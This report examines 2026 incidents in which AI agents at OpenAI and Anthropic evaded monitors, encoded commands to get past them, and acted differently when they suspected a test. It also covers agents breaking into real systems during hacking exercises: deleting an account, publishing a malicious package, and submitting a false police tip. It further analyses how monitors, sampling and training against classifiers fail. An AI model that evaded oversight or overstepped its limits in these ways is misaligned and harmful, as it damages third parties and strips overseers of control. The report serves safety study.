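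After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and instructions used in ChatGPT. But the test didn't measure attempts to alter transcripts, so it doesn't show that the same change would stop an agent from trying to evade its monitor.

Some of the special conditions are also more common than they sound. In two cases, neither of which involved a thousand cooperating agents, a task was impossible by accident. In May 2026, according to OpenAI, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open, and it tried to break through the restriction on internet access. Missing files are common in ordinary office work. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, accidentally made a hacking test unsolvable by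 misconfiguring it. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, and this set off a security alert.

The July agents could also find the kind of fault that misleads monitors. OpenAI reports that one agent exploited a previously unknown flaw in the internal service, which interpreted a single request in two different ways. The service wasn't a monitor, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent achieved its goal. Still, the case shows an AI agent deliberately exploiting a mismatch between two readings of the same input, whereas the faults in coding agents were accidental.

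The case is therefore strong evidence that capable agents will try to deceive a monitor when they believe it could keep them from getting a passing score. It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens in everyday work, where the task is usually possible and no scorer is expected to read the transcript. It provides almost no evidence that these agents wanted to escape human oversight for its own sake.

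### Models that suspect a test

The July agents knew that they were working on a benchmark, but knowing this didn't restrain them. Other models seem to behave better when they think they are being tested, which makes a good test result harder to trust. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. A Chinese news report on the same research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored.

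*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), reports a small experiment that suggests how large the effect can be. In an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Peralice also chose the change of wording that seemed likely to be the most revealing, so the usual effect may be smaller.

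Anthropic looks for the same tendency by examining a model's internal activity. In 43% of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model found that awareness of being tested had influenced a specific choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Another pseudonymous writer, cheema (2026), cites these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how far the model's behaviour in those audits would carry over to work it believed was real.

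## Late and missing review at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies use models to review their own agents' transcripts. In March 2026, OpenAI described how it does this for the coding agents its staff use. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, receives everything an agent saw and did, including its tool calls and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). Serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes.

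Some of the behaviour it found was evasive. Agents had encoded commands to get them past monitors, called other copies of themselves to get round restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. Encoding a command this way is a deliberate attempt to create a parsing gap, because a monitor that reads only the text may not recognise what the shell will decode and run. OpenAI had seen no sabotage or scheming, and thought the agents were too eager to complete the user's task.

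The system covered 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic. The rest came mostly from bespoke or local setups, and an agent in an uncovered setup goes unreviewed every time it runs. The figure includes only coding traffic, so it doesn't measure how closely OpenAI watched evaluations, such as the one in which its agents attacked Hugging Face four months later.

Coverage doesn't measure how many bad actions the monitor recognises, either. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged everything its employees had independently reported, and more. But employees report only what they notice, so this doesn't show how the monitor would handle behaviour designed to evade it. OpenAI was also using its most capable model to monitor agents that might run on the same model. In principle, the monitor could decline to report a copy of itself. Running several monitors over each session, including older models,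 reduces that risk.

### What a 30-minute delay allows

A later review can't undo an action, but it can stop an agent from going further. How much a 30-minute delay matters depends on how fast the agent works, and four incidents at Anthropic give some idea of this.

In each one, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise built by the same outside partner. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access. But according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner had left the exercise connected, and the models broke into real systems. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic numbered the actions in each run. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so the number of actions roughly indicates the timing.

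| Event | Actions since the model reached the real target or the internet | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 starts downloading a company's user email addresses | 25 | 7–25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 deletes a user's account | 95 | 27–93 minutes |
| Claude Mythos 5 publishes a malicious software package | About 1,365 | 7–25 hours |

(The estimates assume that actions were evenly spaced, which they probably weren't.)

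If a monitor had raised an alarm as soon as Opus 4.7 found the real company, and a person had reviewed it 30 minutes later, the download would already have started. The person might still have prevented the deletion.

In the Mythos 5 case, a reviewer would have had far more time, with hours to stop the model before it published a package on PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software. The model spent most of the run trying to register there. Along the way, it tried to use credentials for payment services and to find cryptocurrency so that it could buy a phone number. After the model published the package, PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 outside machines had installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

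Anthropic monitored evaluations much less thoroughly than OpenAI monitored coding agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If a sample contains 10% of transcripts, for example, nine in ten incidents never reach the reviewer.

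### From 141,000 transcripts to 481 million

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed its own incidents, Anthropic began looking for incidents and reported three on 30 July. Two of the three affected organisations hadn't detected the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them, according to CyberScoop. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that this record undercuts one of Anthropic's reasons for considering its risks low, namely that its automated monitoring would notice if its models were badly misbehaving.

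The July search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet during a hacking evaluation. Anthropic used an AI agent for the search to save time, and the agent missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for the evaluator METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, about seven months earlier.

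In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar asked which period, models and types of evaluation the search had covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. These were good questions because the July search failed in its selection of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues had the same difficulty with OpenAI's first selection.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, the logs of subagents (agents that another agent starts) and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

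This design is better because the first scan doesn't depend on anyone knowing which exercises had internet access. But finding the four known incidents is only a weak test of the search. Anthropic already knew about those incidents when it designed the search, and a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The search also can't find an action that wasn't recorded in a transcript.

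### No attempt at concealment

Anthropic found no attempt by the models in the four cases to hide evidence, evade oversight or coordinate with other agents. All of them were trying to solve the exercise. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented this. The model tried to give up seven more times before the run ended, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to escape supervision.

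The long delays therefore came from the network's configuration, the sampling of transcripts and the incomplete search, but the models also contributed to the harm. On 30 July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe their targets were part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote.

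Mythos 5 was also more candid when told its answers would stay private. Anthropic replayed parts of the run and asked the model whether its actions might cause real harm. It acknowledged the possibility in 13% of ordinary answers and 27% of private ones, which Anthropic doesn't consider a large effect. This difference is in the model's answers to later questions, not in the record of what it did, so it doesn't contradict the finding about concealment. But it does make the model's account of its own motives less reliable.

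METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. Anthropic's finding doesn't cover a separate case that AISI reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

### Reasoning that misled the monitor

Anthropic also ran the transcripts of three incidents through monitors it uses elsewhere to see which monitors would have raised an alarm. They included the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each proposed action inline, and an offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterward.

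| Incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Actions the offline monitor flagged | The same monitor without the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% | About 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% | Not reported |
| Internal research model | 7% | Enough to flag the incident | None |

The offline monitor did badly on Mythos 5 because it relied on the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated, and so classified the model's actions as allowed. The transcript was complete and recorded the tool calls accurately, so neither a hash chain nor an outside ledger would have helped. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of misleading anyone, but deliberate deception could have worked the same way.

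Removing the reasoning doesn't work in every case. The monitor for the internal research model raised an alarm only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it in its reasoning. The obvious solution is to run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either run raises an alarm. This would take more compute and probably produce more false alarms.

A monitor could also judge each piece of evidence separately. Anthropic showed the tool outputs from the Mythos 5 run one at a time to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear judgment that the system was real. The fresh copies hadn't committed to a plan, whereas a monitor that reads the whole session can adopt the agent's commitment along with its reasoning.

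### A false tip to the police

Review can miss actions that involve no hacking. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had instructed the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Filling in a form was a predictable result of those instructions, and the model had no apparent reason to hide it.

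CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the event, including the time Anthropic needed to find it. Anthropic had searched 481 million transcripts for incidents comparable to the break-ins, so it could have missed a false tip even if the search included the right transcript.

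The tip did little damage because the website's spam filter removed it before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). This inline check at the receiving end worked without information about who had sent the tip or why.

### One setting for the filter and its log

The longest gap at Anthropic involved people using its models, not agents acting on their own. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons didn't run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. These figures come from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon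 filters off*.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to a reviewer. If blocking and logging had been controlled separately, a reviewer might have learned from the log within days that dangerous requests were getting through. With both off, the lack of alarms was not evidence that there was no misuse.

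Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it was later able to have Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in the period.

| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number |
|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate tests of the safeguards | 378 |
| Others | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read all 62 of the others and a random 30 of the deliberate tests. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, but it relies on one model's reading, and the protection was still missing for 11 months. Anthropic concluded that other similar faults were now more likely to exist. It also corrected its February 2026 risk report, which hadn't considered these platforms, and raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

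In April 2026, an outside tip revealed another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but by then the access had been open for several weeks.

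### Blocking actions before they run

After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training, as well as hacking evaluations of unreleased models. It told Axios that it paused the training to give itself time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). OpenAI had already committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

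Anthropic's main new control is a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks such an action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, though it built them with those incidents in mind.

Ending the task is a useful precaution because it prevents the agent from using a refusal to improve its next attempt. In the replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a refusal from auto mode by trying something similar.

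Anthropic also asked outside testers to check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, and phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has misconfigured the network, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false. But an instruction can become less effective during a long run. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the limits immediately before a harmful action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the action, it stopped in only 40%. Testers therefore also need a live monitor that is given the limits and can end the run.

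Anthropic extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These controls would address the kind of mistake that left the biological classifiers off, provided that somebody also checks the controls.

### Training against a monitor

Using a blocking classifier during training, unlike using one in an evaluation, risks teaching the model to evade it. If the model loses its reward whenever the classifier catches it, avoiding detection earns the same reward as behaving well.

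Suppose a model succeeds at a task honestly with probability *p*. It can also take a forbidden shortcut, which always earns the reward unless a monitor catches it, and the monitor does so with probability *q*. If each success is worth 1 and getting caught is worth nothing, honest work earns *p* on average and the shortcut earns 1 − *q*. Training favours the shortcut whenever

1 − *q* > *p*

If honest work succeeds with probability *p* = 0.3 and the monitor catches the shortcut with probability *q* = 0.9, honest work earns an average reward of 0.3 and the shortcut earns 0.1, so the monitor seems to work. But if the model finds a version of the shortcut that the monitor catches only half the time, that version earns 0.5 and training reinforces it. On an impossible task *p* is zero, so any shortcut that sometimes gets past the monitor earns more than honest work.

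Anthropic says it modified the training version of its classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. That incentive is difficult to remove completely. Even if a developer discarded every run that the classifier flagged, so that getting caught carried no penalty, the shortcuts that the classifier missed would still earn rewards. A more direct solution is to remove the tasks that reward shortcuts, which Anthropic has also tried. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken instructions or rewards that a model could obtain by cheating. Even then, some flawed tasks stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

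In February 2026, during the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw the model begin addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had apparently learned this from tasks that did mention one. It also added too many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the tasks.

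Anthropic had also accidentally trained some models on their chain of thought. If training rewards or penalises the reasoning itself, a model may learn to write reasoning that scores well regardless of what it is going to do. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that this significantly reduces confidence that the reasoning reveals an intention to misbehave. The most recent error it describes affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

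Nobody has shown that these accidents caused the reasoning that misled the monitor in the Mythos 5 case. Anthropic looked for a cause in the model's training and found no single cause. Milder forms of biased reasoning didn't become more common as training went on, but it is unclear how closely they relate to the reasoning in the Mythos 5 run. In a separate evaluation, models showed less biased reasoning when Anthropic had added more training tasks designed to teach good behaviour.
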